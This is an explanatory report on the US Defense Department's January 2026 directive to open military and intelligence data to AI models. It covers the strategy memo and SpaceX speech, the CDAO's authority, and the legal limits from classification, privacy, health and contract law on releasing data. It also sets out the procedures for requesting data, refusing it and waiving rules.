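# Opening US military and intelligence data to AI models under the Pentagon's 2026 AI Acceleration Strategy

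## What the January 2026 directive orders

The AI Acceleration Strategy is a program that the US Department of Defense began in January 2026 to use commercial AI models throughout the American military. As part of it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed services, the defense agencies and the combatant commands (the joint headquarters that run operations in a region, or in a field such as cyberspace) to open their data to AI. The order covers data from the software that runs military operations and from the department's own intelligence agencies. Since September 2025 the department has also been called the Department of War, which the Congressional Research Service, in *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), calls a "secondary" designation. Only Congress can change the legal name.

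Three texts set out the order. The first is *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memo issued under Hegseth's letterhead on January 9. It devotes one paragraph to data, which it counts among the "foundational AI enablers" for seven showcase projects. The projects include AI agents for battle management, faster simulation, and a scheme for turning intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The second is *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, a speech three days later in which Hegseth presented the strategy to the company's staff in Texas in broader and harsher terms. The third, *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (Department of War, 2026), is also dated January 9. It breaks up Advana, the Pentagon's existing data repository, so that its core can become a shared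 War Data Platform.

The Advana memo is Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg's, although press reports credit it to Hegseth. The letterhead is the deputy secretary's, the writer asks for status reports to "my office", and the Secretary appears only in the third person. MeriTalk quoted the memo's closing lines as Hegseth's writing, and Breaking Defense, in *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*, counted it among three Hegseth memos that the Pentagon released on the evening of the speech. The error matters mainly because Feinberg also settles the worst disputes over data.

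### The wording of the memo and the speech

Hegseth told the SpaceX audience that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for data and AI, would "make all appropriate data available across federated IT systems for AI exploitation". Federated systems stay where they are and connect to one another instead of moving their data into one central store. He said the order covered "mission systems across every service and component". Mission systems are those the military uses to run operations, such as command, targeting, sensor or logistics software, as opposed to payroll or office email.

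Hegseth's memo contains neither phrase. It directs the CDAO to enforce existing rules, the 2021 "DoD Data Decrees", and authorizes it to "direct release of any DoW data to cleared users with valid purpose".

| | Strategy memo, January 9 | SpaceX speech, January 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | "any DoW data" | "all appropriate data", including "mission systems" |
| Intended users | "cleared users with valid purpose" | "operators, engineers and industry" |
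| Limit | "consistent with security guidelines" | the word "appropriate"; nothing about clearances |
| Intelligence data | "parallel treatment" | "the same treatment", for "appropriate data" |
| Penalty for holding out | none | power to "reassign or terminate personnel or withhold funding" |

The memo covers "any" data, which is wider than the speech's "all appropriate" data, but it lets the CDAO direct the release of that data to particular people who hold clearances and have a reason. In the speech, Hegseth described the data as always available for AI to use. Under the memo, officials must catalog their office's data and answer requests for it, whereas an official who heard only the speech might conclude that the office's mission systems must connect now. The memo is the better guide to what officials have to do, since it is a written direction addressed to them, while the speech was an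 announcement to a company's employees. Hegseth did not define "appropriate", "valid purpose" or "security guidelines" in either place, though how much data is opened depends heavily on what they mean.

The speech and the memo differ most on punishment. In the speech, Hegseth said persistent barriers would go to the deputy secretary, who could move or dismiss staff or cut off money "within the statutory limits". Under the memo, barriers also go to the deputy secretary, but there is no penalty. Perhaps a penalty clause exists in a document the Pentagon has not released, or perhaps Hegseth was only reminding people of powers that a defense secretary and deputy already hold over staff and budgets.

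The memo does apply softer pressure. Hegseth told officials to treat risk tradeoffs and "equities" (agencies' stakes in a matter) "as if we were at war". He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. In the speech he said more bluntly that "data hoarding is now a national security risk".

### Why Hegseth wants the data opened

Hegseth argues in the memo that twenty years of fighting and intelligence work have given the United States "combat-proven operational data" that other countries' forces can't reproduce. AI, he said at SpaceX, "is only as good as the data that feeds it". But he wrote that the data advantage "is meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit it", and too much of the data is "stranded" in "bespoke program databases". Typically, a program office buys a sensor or a logistics tool, a contractor builds a database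 around it, and people outside the program have trouble finding or reading the data.

He also blamed "Title 10 or Title 50 stovepipes". Title 10 of the United States Code covers the armed forces, and Title 50 covers war and national defense, including much of the law on intelligence. Officials use the two numbers as shorthand for military operations and intelligence activities, which have different overseers in Congress and different rules on collecting, keeping and sharing information. The law separates the two less clearly than the shorthand suggests, because the defense secretary has duties under both titles and several intelligence agencies are part of the Pentagon. Some of what Hegseth calls stovepipes are habits or department policies, which he can change by memo, but others are set by statute, which the Barrier Removal Board has no power to override.

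People inside the Pentagon have long complained about stranded data, under both parties, and there is little reason to doubt them. The size of the advantage is harder to judge, because Hegseth did not estimate how much of the data is good enough to use or explain how records of the last twenty years' campaigns would help in a different kind of war.

Hegseth also told officials in the memo that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its designers and users intend. If he meant that, he was accepting that the military will field some models that do not quite do so. But "alignment" could partly mean agreement among offices, because in the speech the same thought comes right after a complaint about staffing and committee cycles that take months or years. Hegseth did not say which he meant. The sentence is about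 military AI in general, but he applied the same attitude to data at SpaceX, where he described barriers to data sharing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

Defense One, in *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), objected that the strategy doesn't mention ethical use and leaves out the department's own AI ethics principles. The article acknowledged that people generally see the push to remove data barriers and the use of open system designs as good for startups and faster innovation. In his speech, Hegseth instead redefined responsible AI as truthful AI "employed securely and within the laws". In line with that definition, the memo requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Security rules and the law therefore remain as the limits on both data and models, and their effect depends on how strictly they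 are enforced.

### What was old and what was new

The principle behind the order was almost five years old. On May 5, 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, issued the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021), which contains the five data decrees. In plain words, they tell the department to:

1. share data as widely as possible, and treat all of it as a resource of the whole department;
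2. list its data in a federated catalog, along with common specifications for the interfaces;
3. provide automated interfaces that other machines can reach and read, using industry-standard technology that no single company owns;
4. store data so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software;
5. follow the best industry practice in authentication, access management, encryption and monitoring.

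A data catalog is a searchable list of what data an organization holds, which interfaces provide it, and how to get access. It does not contain the data itself. The fifth decree, which is easy to overlook in discussions of "unlocking" data, is a security rule, so an order to enforce the decrees includes it.

Hicks also gave the department's chief data officer access to all of its data and told that officer to "facilitate the adjudication" of disputes over sharing. On paper, then, the whole department already had a claim on every office's data in 2021. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) repeated the principle, but left the data with the offices that produce it and relied on consensus to get it shared. It also put data quality first, at the base of a pyramid with AI at the top. Hegseth's data paragraph covers access but not quality,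 though Feinberg's Advana memo calls for quality assurance of financial, acquisition, logistics and readiness data.

Defense One described the data order as a push to fulfil a four-year-old goal. Breaking Defense wrote of "new teeth" in Biden-era rules, which seems right. In 2021 the chief data officer could look at all data and help settle disputes, but the CDAO can now direct an office to release its data to others, and an office that refuses has a week to justify itself. Hegseth also named intelligence data explicitly, which Hicks had not done.

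The directive also changes the main purpose of sharing data. Hicks listed joint operations, decision support for senior leaders and executive analytics as the uses, and mentioned AI only in passing. Hegseth wants the data "for AI exploitation" first. He also extended the decrees to purchasing, so managers who buy AI systems must insist on interfaces open enough for another company to connect "without prime contractor support". This requirement is aimed more at the contractors who built the databases than at the officials who control them. It may prove as useful as the threats, because a willing official still cannot share data that only the original supplier's software can read.

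### The offices and the people who run them

The CDAO dates from 2021. It absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, Advana and the chief data officer's role (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden's executive order*). This put the 2021 authority over data in the same office as the push for AI. In August 2025 Feinberg moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The office described the move in its notice as a way to accelerate AI across the department (CDAO, 2025). Emil Michael is both the under secretary and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

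An office that turns down a CDAO request must defend its refusal to the research under secretary, who is the CDAO's superior. Any further appeal goes to Feinberg, who placed the CDAO under the under secretary. This makes for quick decisions, but in the public version of the process only officials charged with speeding up AI have a formal part, so a data owner worried about security has to persuade people whose main job is to get the data moving.

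Cameron Stanley runs the CDAO. Hegseth announced the appointment in the SpaceX speech. According to the CDAO's *Leadership* page, Stanley came from Amazon Web Services and was chief data officer to the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security from 2022 to 2024. Brad Hansell, the current under secretary, is responsible for opening the intelligence data.

Two former directors of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center were wary of the wider reorganization. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, told Breaking Defense that the changes "look pretty good on paper", but predicted friction from unclear boundaries between the chief technology officer, the CDAO and other innovation offices. Mike Groen, Shanahan's successor, agreed and looked forward to people writing code instead of organization charts.

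On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which summarizes the official statement. The name follows a September executive order in which President Trump told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, pointed out that the new term does not change existing regulations or mark a technical milestone. Stanley remains in charge, and the office's programs continue.

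The office's website moved from AI.mil to SI.mil, and its leadership page now lists only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Earlier versions named more officials, and Pentagon spokespersons gave Vincent no current account of how the office is organized. This makes it harder to work out who decides what in an office that can order the release of any data in the department.

### Clearances, need-to-know and Impact Levels

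The memo's phrase "cleared users with valid purpose" relies on the ordinary classification system. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels of classified information according to the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the standard for classification and that no single item reveals. A large body of controlled unclassified information falls below these levels. It is sensitive enough to need protection but is not legally secret.

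A security clearance means that the government has vetted a person for a classification level. Under the need-to-know rule, that person may read only the classified information their work requires. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies foreign shipyards, for example, is not entitled to read the files on a raid.

"Valid purpose" is probably the same test as need-to-know, applied by a different office, although the memo does not use the older term. A looser test would fit poorly with Hegseth's own condition that releases be "consistent with security guidelines", since need-to-know is among the most basic of those guidelines. The office that holds information usually decides whether an outsider needs it. The CDAO can now make that decision over the holder's objection, though it will often know less than the holder about what makes a given file dangerous.

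The Pentagon assigns each cloud system an Impact Level (IL) according to the most sensitive data it may hold. IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data, IL6 covers secret data, and IL7 is a semi-official name for anything above secret. A system's Impact Level has no bearing on need-to-know, so a cloud authorized to hold secret files may hold many that most of its cleared users have no reason to open.

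Hegseth's memo calls for the models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, to reach some three million military and civilian staff "at all classification levels". In his January speech at SpaceX, he promised leading models on every classified network "very soon". At the time, the portal could handle nothing above controlled unclassified information (IL5), the level for which the CDAO's history page says its tools are certified.

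## Which data the directive covers

Read literally, Hegseth's Department of War memo covers everything the Pentagon records, from drone video to payroll. It calls for catalogs "across all classification levels" and lists no exceptions. But the data varies greatly between systems, both in what an AI model could learn from it and in how tightly other rules restrict its use.

### Data from operations and equipment

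The Pentagon's current AI work began in 2017 with Project Maven, whose engineers set out to build models that would flag objects worth examining in drone video. Intelligence analysts were then spending sixteen-hour days watching the video, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May in *Written Statement for the Record*. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-supported software for targeting and command.

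A model could learn more from targeting records than from raw video. Stanley credited Maven and the War Data Platform with helping American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Records that pair sensor data with commanders' decisions would be good training material for a model that proposes targets. But the model would learn to imitate the commanders' mistakes too, unless the records also reliably showed what each strike hit.

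Some of the most useful sensor data is new. In March the AI company Applied Intuition delivered a first Data Edge Collection Kit to the Navy, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026). The kit gathers thousands of hours of data about a ship's surroundings and converts it into a form that developers can use for AI. Jason Brown, who runs the company's defense business, compared it to the data collection behind driverless cars. For a drone boat steering through traffic, data from an ordinary week at sea may be more useful than an archive from Afghanistan, although Hegseth's case rests on two decades of past operations.

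Stanley named two logistics systems that now exchange data with the War Data Platform. The military uses GATES to process and track air cargo and passengers, and TRAC2ES to arrange medical evacuations. A model could learn from such records how long a pallet actually takes to reach a given base, or which route is about to become congested. Transport data also includes information about people. A U.S. Transportation Command notice in the Federal Register (2014) covers both the travel of individuals and the shipping of their personal property.

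Maintenance data comes from inspections, repair logs and sensors. Gecko Robotics, whose inspection robots use ultrasonic sensors, announced a five-year Navy contract in March worth up to $71 million. Cushman reported in *Gecko Robotics brings robotic inspection technology to US Pacific Fleet* that the first award covers 18 ships of the Pacific Fleet. With enough readings, a model could predict which parts of a ship will wear out first. Readings from across a fleet would also show which ships are unfit to sail, so readiness data can be more sensitive than the repair logs it draws on.

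### Data about people and money

The Pentagon's central manpower database shows how much a personnel file can hold. Its records on active-duty troops go back to 1968. According to its privacy notice in the Federal Register (2026), it includes pay, home addresses, aptitude scores, performance ratings, fingerprints, drug tests, hospital treatment and the identities of people involved in child or domestic abuse. A model could use these records to predict who will leave the service or which specialties will run short. It could also help a supervisor pry into subordinates' private lives.

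Personnel data also has a quality problem. In its April *Data Strategy*, the Department of the Air Force (2026) said that human error during data entry has far-reaching effects, particularly on personnel records. A model trained on those records would learn the errors.

Advana, which draws on 437 systems, was originally used for financial data, MeriTalk reported. In a related 2020 privacy notice, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, the Department of Defense comptroller's office described a Defense Repository for Common Enterprise Data that would automate transactions and produce audit reports. The next year the department extended the notice to several information systems with records on troops, retirees, dependents and civilian staff, according to MeriTalk. A model could search this kind of data for duplicate payments or match invoices to contracts. In *Major changes to Pentagon's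 financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*, Vincent (2026) reported in November that the Pentagon's new approach to audits depends on that platform.

### Listing data, querying it and training on it

An office can make data "available for AI" in very different ways. It can list the data in a catalog, let a model look up records when someone asks a question, or let developers train a model on the data. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers.

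The CDAO's old policy-search tool, GAMECHANGER, is a simple case of querying. The CDAO announced that users would be able to search the same policies through GenAI.mil instead. The Navy is trying both querying and training. In *GenAI at Sea for Naval Surface Forces*, Navy commander Fox (2026) described an assistant that looks up material for sailors who maintain SPY radars, and a separate project that collects data aboard crewed warships to train unmanned vessels.

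Hegseth's order plainly supports listing data, because it requires every service and component to keep a catalog. It also supports queries, but only for "cleared users with valid purpose". A model holds no clearance, so the person asking presumably needs one.

The evidence that the directive covers training is weaker. Hegseth wrote in the memo of "AI exploitation" and of data that "developers and operators" need, and developers usually want data to build or train something. But the memo's data paragraph doesn't mention training, and Hegseth didn't mention it when he discussed data at SpaceX. The condition about cleared users also fits training badly, since nobody knows during training who will later use the model.

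Stanley, who has to enforce the order, evidently expects training to happen. The May testimony describes planned national computing centers that would "train the largest, most complex foundational AI models on national scale classified datasets". Smaller regional centers would fine-tune, or further train, existing models to recognize local military equipment or understand dialects in intercepted communications. These plans don't show that any particular dataset is open for training now.

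The choice among these matters because an official can delete a catalog entry or withdraw access in an afternoon, while a record is hard to remove from a trained model. Even "access" may be broader than it sounds. The definition in the Department of the Air Force strategy includes "non-person entities", a term that covers AI models, and extends to creating, updating and deleting data as well as reading it.

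### What "appropriate" leaves out

Because Hegseth did not define "appropriate", existing laws, contracts and agreements largely determine which data qualifies. The main ones predate today's AI models and mostly restrict who may receive information and for what purpose. AI projects must follow those limits.

**Records about individuals.** The Privacy Act of 1974 protects US citizens and lawful permanent residents. It applies to a "system of records", which the Federal Register notice describes as a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. The agency may not disclose such a record without the person's written consent unless an exception applies. One exception allows disclosure to the agency's own staff who need the record for their jobs, and the Pentagon counts as a single agency for this purpose. Another allows "routine uses",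 which are disclosures to outsiders that the agency has announced publicly and that are compatible with the reason for collecting the record.

The act limits access and requires public notice, but it does not bar AI use. An official who needs a soldier's file may ask a government-run model about it, much as the official could open the file before. An AI company that receives the file needs an exception because it is an outsider. The manpower database's notice allows disclosure to contractors when "necessary to accomplish an agency function related to this system of records". That would probably cover building a tool to forecast pilot shortages, but probably not improving a general-purpose model that the company sells to everyone.

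The notices have hardly changed. The Pentagon reissued the manpower notice in March, less than two months after Hegseth's memo, but the changes it announced mainly concern data matching with other agencies. The Department of War's *DoW-Wide SORNs*, an index of department-wide privacy notices, still gives January 2021 as the date of the common enterprise data notice and lists none specifically for AI. An old notice can cover a new tool that serves the same purpose, so this doesn't prove a violation, but soldiers can't tell from the index whether their records feed a model.

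**Health information.** The federal health-privacy rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds health plans, most care providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. They may use identifiable information for treatment, payment and running their services. For most other purposes, they need the patient's authorization or a specific exception. Except for treatment, they must generally limit the information they use or share to the minimum necessary. One exception lets them give commanders information about service members that the military mission requires, but it doesn't cover those members' families.

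HIPAA limits AI use of health data but does not forbid it. A military hospital could use a model to help treat patients, as long as every company handling the data accepts HIPAA's obligations. HIPAA does not cover records whose identifying details have been removed to its standard, so these are the easiest health data to train on.

**Contractors' technical data.** Companies that build weapons and software often keep rights in the drawings, specifications and code they deliver. Under the standard defense procurement clauses, those rights depend mainly on who paid for the development:

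- If the government paid for all of it, the government may use and release the data as it likes.
- If the government and the company shared the cost, the government may use the data, and let others use it, for government purposes but not commercial ones.
- If the company paid, the government may use technical data internally, but with narrow exceptions it needs written permission to release the data to outsiders.

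The government usually gets unlimited rights in manuals for operating and maintaining equipment, regardless of who paid to develop the equipment. Using an AI assistant to look up radar repair manuals on the Navy's own computers therefore carries fairly little legal risk. The Navy would need the designer's permission to give an AI company privately funded design drawings for training. If the design was jointly funded, a license for government purposes would be hard to reconcile with training a model that the AI company also sells commercially.

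The law firm Holland & Knight predicted in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) that the January memos would press suppliers to expose more of their interfaces and data formats. It advised suppliers to settle their data rights carefully so that they could permit integration and still protect trade secrets. Contract files also contain rival companies' bids, which federal law forbids officials to disclose before an award except to people authorized to see them. This effectively bars officials from putting those bids into a model that staff outside the selection process can use.

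**Data from allies.** Agreements on sharing classified information typically forbid the recipient to pass it to a third party or use it for a new purpose without the supplier's consent. An ally can therefore block any AI use that requires its consent. Whether an American AI company counts as a third party depends on the agreement and on the company's role. This matters in practice. Stanley told Congress that the War Data Platform runs inside Sky Blue, an environment that the United States, NATO and the European Union share for training and security assistance to Ukraine.

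Much of the data described above is **controlled unclassified information**. Government-wide rules allow officials to share it for a "lawful government purpose" if no other law or marking forbids it. Officials may put it into an AI system approved for that level, such as GenAI.mil, but not into a public chatbot. Hegseth's "valid purpose" therefore adds little to the existing test for unclassified data.

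Under these rules, whether data is "appropriate" is mostly a judgment about the particular dataset, user and purpose. Hegseth may have left the term undefined because any fixed list would be too broad for some uses and too narrow for others. The burden falls on the officials who have to make that judgment, after a speech in which Hegseth threatened people who hold data back and mentioned no penalty for sharing too much.

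The Barrier Removal Board cannot remove all of these restrictions. It cannot waive the Privacy Act or other statutes. Contracts and allied agreements are not statutes, but they give companies and allies rights that the board cannot waive on its own.

### One soldier's evacuation record

Suppose a sergeant wounded overseas needs surgery that the nearest field hospital cannot provide. Staff there use TRAC2ES to enter a patient movement request, which has a clinical and an administrative part, according to the training slides *TRANSCOM Regulating and Command and Control Evacuation System*. The mobile version can receive information from the patient's electronic medical record, according to *TRAC2ES Mobile*. The system then matches the sergeant to a hospital bed and a flight, and staff can track the journey.

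Fehringer's *Try deciphering TRAC2ES* reports that more than 300 military treatment facilities use TRAC2ES. It has up to 8,000 users at a time, according to a Transportation Command notice quoted in OrangeSlices AI's *USTRANSCOM RFI*. Stanley described it to Congress as one of the "logistics and personnel datasets" on the War Data Platform. That description leaves out health, but the Department of the Air Force's privacy notice for the system, *F044 AF TRANSCOM A* (2012), lists the patient's diagnosis among the contents.

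| Part of the record | Kind of data | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Flight, bed and destination | Logistics | Security rules and need-to-know |
| Name, Social Security number, rank, duty station | Personnel | Privacy Act |
| Diagnosis and special medical needs | Health | Privacy Act and health-privacy rules |
| Alcohol or drug treatment, if any | Health | A separate confidentiality law that overrides the Privacy Act |

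Listing TRAC2ES in a catalog reveals nothing about the sergeant. An evacuation planner should be able to ask which flights have room, and a surgeon at the receiving hospital should be able to ask about the wound. If an officer on a promotion board asks about the same wound out of curiosity, the system should refuse, even if the officer has a clearance and an account on the platform. The software therefore has to check why someone is asking as well as who they are.

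Whether a record can be used for training depends largely on whether it still identifies the sergeant. The privacy notice allows statistical work "without identifying personal information", so a model that forecasts demand for beds from anonymous records has a good claim to comply. A general-purpose model trained on complete records does not, unless the department stretches the notice's catch-all reference to "official purposes". Records of alcohol or drug treatment need more care because the confidentiality law lets the uniformed services exchange them among themselves, and an AI company is not part of those services.

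The sergeant has these protections, but TRAC2ES also covers NATO and coalition troops, detainees and prisoners of war. Most of them are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, so the Privacy Act does not apply to them. HIPAA may not help either, because its privacy rule exempts care that the Pentagon provides overseas to foreign national beneficiaries. An allied soldier's main protection may be whatever their government negotiated.

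### Definitions published since January

The Pentagon has published no definition of "appropriate" data since the speech. A definition would most likely appear in a new department-wide data strategy, which the Department of the Air Force called "pending" in April. Air Force officials had reviewed a draft to keep their own strategy consistent with it. The new department-wide strategy does not appear to have been published by early December 2026, so the Department of Defense's 2023 strategy remains the latest published version.

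The services have also been setting their own rules for which data to cover. The Air Force's data strategy covers all its data at every level, up to the tightly restricted Special Access Programs, except for intelligence data and systems that the Director of National Intelligence governs. But its officials wrote that poor labeling and cataloging had made most of the service's data impossible to find or use. The separate *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of the Air Force, 2026) asks the people responsible for each mission to help identify and prepare "mission-critical datasets," which is a much smaller and more realistic target than all data.

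The Marine Corps went further on December 2. *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship* (Harper, 2026) reports that the service sorted its data into 26 domains, such as aviation and intelligence, and ordered all its official programs and record-keeping systems to connect to the War Data Platform and the Navy's Jupiter platform. Officials called data stewards must make "approved authoritative data sets" usable for analysis on those platforms. So a Marine system may have to connect even if only some of its data has approval for wider use.

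The Navy may also open some data in wartime that is off limits in peacetime. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao ordered the creation of an AI War Council by the end of December 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). The council's jobs include acting to "pre-authorize wartime modifications to data sharing, classification", and the authority to deploy AI. Because these changes would be approved in advance, they could take effect on the first day of a war, though the council cannot suspend a statute or give consent for an ally.

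## How data is catalogued, requested and refused

Hegseth's procedure starts with data catalogs, because people can only request data they know about. Under the Department of War memo, the services and other components had 30 days from January 9, 2026, until February 8, to deliver their catalogs to the CDAO.

### The catalogs

A catalog has to show a component's "system interfaces, data assets, and access mechanisms". For a squadron's engine records, the data asset might be a table of inspections and repairs. The interface lets another program query that table, and the access mechanism is the account or approval a user needs to use it. The catalogs are federated, so each component keeps its own.

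One list can't safely cover every classification level, because the name of a secret program may itself be secret. A component presumably needs a separate list on each network, so someone searching the unclassified list will see only part of what exists.

The deadline was easier to meet than it looks. Components should have had catalogs since 2021, when the data decrees called for them, and Hegseth asked only for "current catalogs" with "all available updates", so an office could comply by handing over a poor one. The Department of the Air Force had a head start, since an April 2021 memo directed its offices to list their data in an Enterprise Data Catalog. Yet its data strategy, published two months after Hegseth's deadline, still cited poor cataloging as a problem.

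In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Navy lieutenant Courtney (2026) counted the data orders among the memo's strongest provisions and credited them with solving the problem of finding data. That seems generous, given the Air Force's experience. Courtney was more cautious about using the data once it is found. If the Army wants to retrain a Navy model on Army records, and the two services use different labels or formats, the work stalls while engineers convert the records, even if they are all in a catalog.

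These catalogs are also separate from the public dataset inventories that the OPEN Government Data Act required federal agencies to work on by the end of September 2026. FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026) described data leaders across the government trading advice on meeting that deadline. The February deadline, by contrast, rests on Hegseth's memo alone, not on a statute.

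### Requests and refusals

In its only sentence on refusals, the memo requires an office that denies a CDAO data request to justify the denial within seven days to the research under secretary, Emil Michael, who will "remediate or escalate to the Deputy Secretary". Read literally, this gives Michael no way to uphold a refusal, though in practice he can surely accept a good one. Hegseth implied as much at SpaceX when he warned that people who deny requests "better have a good justification" (quoted in GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI*, 2026).

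The sentence sets no deadline for answering a request, so an office could stall for a month without denying anything. It also sets no deadline for Michael, and it leaves unclear whether an offer with conditions counts as a denial.

The rule also covers only requests from the CDAO, although Hegseth's speech referred to "data access requests" in general. Under the memo's wording, the seven-day rule applies to a request from an AI team in an Army laboratory only if the CDAO takes it up. The CDAO can also order the release of data, and Hegseth didn't explain when it should do that instead of making a request.

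The Pentagon set up a procedure for these disputes in February 2022. The office that wanted the data made its case in writing and described the access controls it would apply. The office that had refused then had ten working days to reply.

The procedure was consistent with the CDAO's instructions at the time. When the office opened in February 2022, Deputy Secretary Hicks told it in the Department of Defense's *Memorandum on the Initial Operating Capability* to break down barriers to data "within appropriate DoD institutional processes".

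Hegseth moved the burden of justification from the office that wants the data to the office that holds it. In 2022 the holder could wait until the requester had explained the request in writing. Now the CDAO only has to ask, and the holder must justify any refusal in about half the time. The eventual users still need a "valid purpose", but his memo doesn't require anyone to state that purpose in writing or describe how the users will protect the data. The second omission is arguably more serious for the holder, because the safety of a release often depends on the proposed controls.

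The older procedure may still be in force. Hegseth didn't mention it in the memo, and the CDAO still listed it among the data resources on its website in July 2026. If so, it presumably governs disputes over data requests from anyone other than the CDAO.

### One dispute under both procedures

Suppose an AI team at an Army laboratory wants the repair logs for a type of Air Force fighter to build a model that predicts which engine parts will fail. The Air Force office that keeps the logs refuses, saying that together they would show how many of the jets can fly on a given day. The dates below are invented, on the assumption that the team needs a week to write its case and that the seven days run from the refusal.

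| Date in 2026 | Under the 2022 procedure | Under the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 2 | The team asks for the logs | The CDAO asks for the logs on the team's behalf |
| Friday, March 6 | The Air Force office refuses | The Air Force office refuses |
| Friday, March 13 | The team submits its case and its proposed access controls | The office's justification is due to the research under secretary |
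| Friday, March 27 | The office's reply is due | No set date: the under secretary remedies the refusal or sends it to the deputy secretary |

Under the new rule, the dispute reaches a senior official two weeks before a reply would have come under the old one, which is a meaningful gain for a team with a six-month project.

The old procedure also had an advantage, because to write its case the team had to consider what would worry the Air Force. It might have offered to work from a random sample of engines with the aircraft numbers removed, which would be enough to study worn parts but not to count flyable jets. Under the new rule nobody has to make that offer, though a sensible Air Force official would propose the sample instead of refusing. A model for such a compromise already existed. According to *Enhancing enterprise data access and availability* (Garrett, 2024), the CDAO encouraged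 components in early 2024 to consider audited, read-only access to data. With such access, the team could read the logs but not change them, and the Air Force would have a record of who looked at what.

The outcome also depends on why the office refused. If its only reason was that the team had not signed a support agreement, its case would be weak, because in 2021 the Air Force dropped that requirement for exchanges among its own offices. The office would have a strong case if the engine's maker had paid to develop some of the technical data in the logs and had not agreed to its release. Neither Michael nor Feinberg could override that objection by memo, but someone would have to find and read the contract within the week.

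### The Barrier Removal Board

An office may also refuse because a rule forbids the release. Hegseth's remedy is the monthly Barrier Removal Board, which Michael was to set up. It can waive "non-statutory requirements" and refer other obstacles to more senior officials. In the speech he called it a "barrier removal SWAT team", according to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The naval blogger CDR Salamander, in *Hegseth at Starbase*, recalled serving on an earlier "Barrier Removal Team" in the mid-2000s, apparently without much fondness.

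Michael therefore judges refusals and also oversees the body that can waive the rules behind them. If an office bases a refusal on department policy, he could overrule the refusal and the body could waive the policy. A refusal based on a statute is much harder to overturn.

| Data safeguard | Main source | Can the Board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on disclosing records about individuals | Privacy Act | No |
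| Limits on who may see nuclear weapons design information | Atomic Energy Act | No |
| An information security program with regular testing | Federal Information Security Modernization Act | No |
| A policy on AI security threats, including data leakage | Defense authorization act for 2026 | No |
| Classification and need-to-know | Executive Order 13526 | Almost certainly not |
| Authority to operate, the approval a system needs before it joins a network | Department policy that carries out security law | In part |
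| Data-sharing agreements between Pentagon offices | Mostly department policy | Usually, unless a statute calls for one |
| Standard descriptions of datasets used in testing | Department test manual | Yes |

Hegseth did not define "non-statutory", so it is unclear how the term applies to the middle of the table. The Board cannot waive the classification rules, even though they come from an executive order and are therefore literally non-statutory. The president's order binds the defense secretary, who cannot give a board a power that the secretary lacks.

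Authority to operate is a harder case because Congress requires the department to protect and test its systems, but the department chose most of the forms, signatures and steps. The Board can presumably remove a duplicate review. Removing every review would in effect waive the statute, and there is no published test for where between the two the Board has to stop. Legal requirements don't always add delay. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that Congress has also written into law that services should accept one another's authorizations.

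On July 13 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its program for certifying that contractors protect sensitive unclassified data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. That phase was due to begin on November 10. The Pentagon also started a review meant to reduce the burden on companies while preserving security. The article doesn't connect the suspension to the Board. But the 2026 defense act tells the Pentagon to build its AI security framework on top of existing ones, including this certification program, as Courtney noted. The department still owes Congress that framework despite the suspension.

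That act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found that many of them speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to develop standards and other means of governing its AI. The Board can't waive any of these provisions, but the department can fail to carry them out. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had not set up the testing sandbox, evaluation team or governance body that the act provided for, although all three deadlines had passed.

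The Board's waivers carry a further risk. Jessica Tillipman, a George Washington University law professor interviewed in *Professor* (Kirkland, 2026), pointed out that the memo doesn't mention compensating controls. These are substitute protections that an office adds when it drops the usual one, such as closer logging of a system that has skipped a review. The Board can require them, but Hegseth didn't tell it to.

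### What has happened since January

There appears to be no published count of delivered catalogs, escalated refusals or Board waivers. This is partly to be expected, because catalogs of secret systems are also secret and officials don't usually publicize their disputes. But the Pentagon could say how many components met the February deadline without revealing anything about their data.

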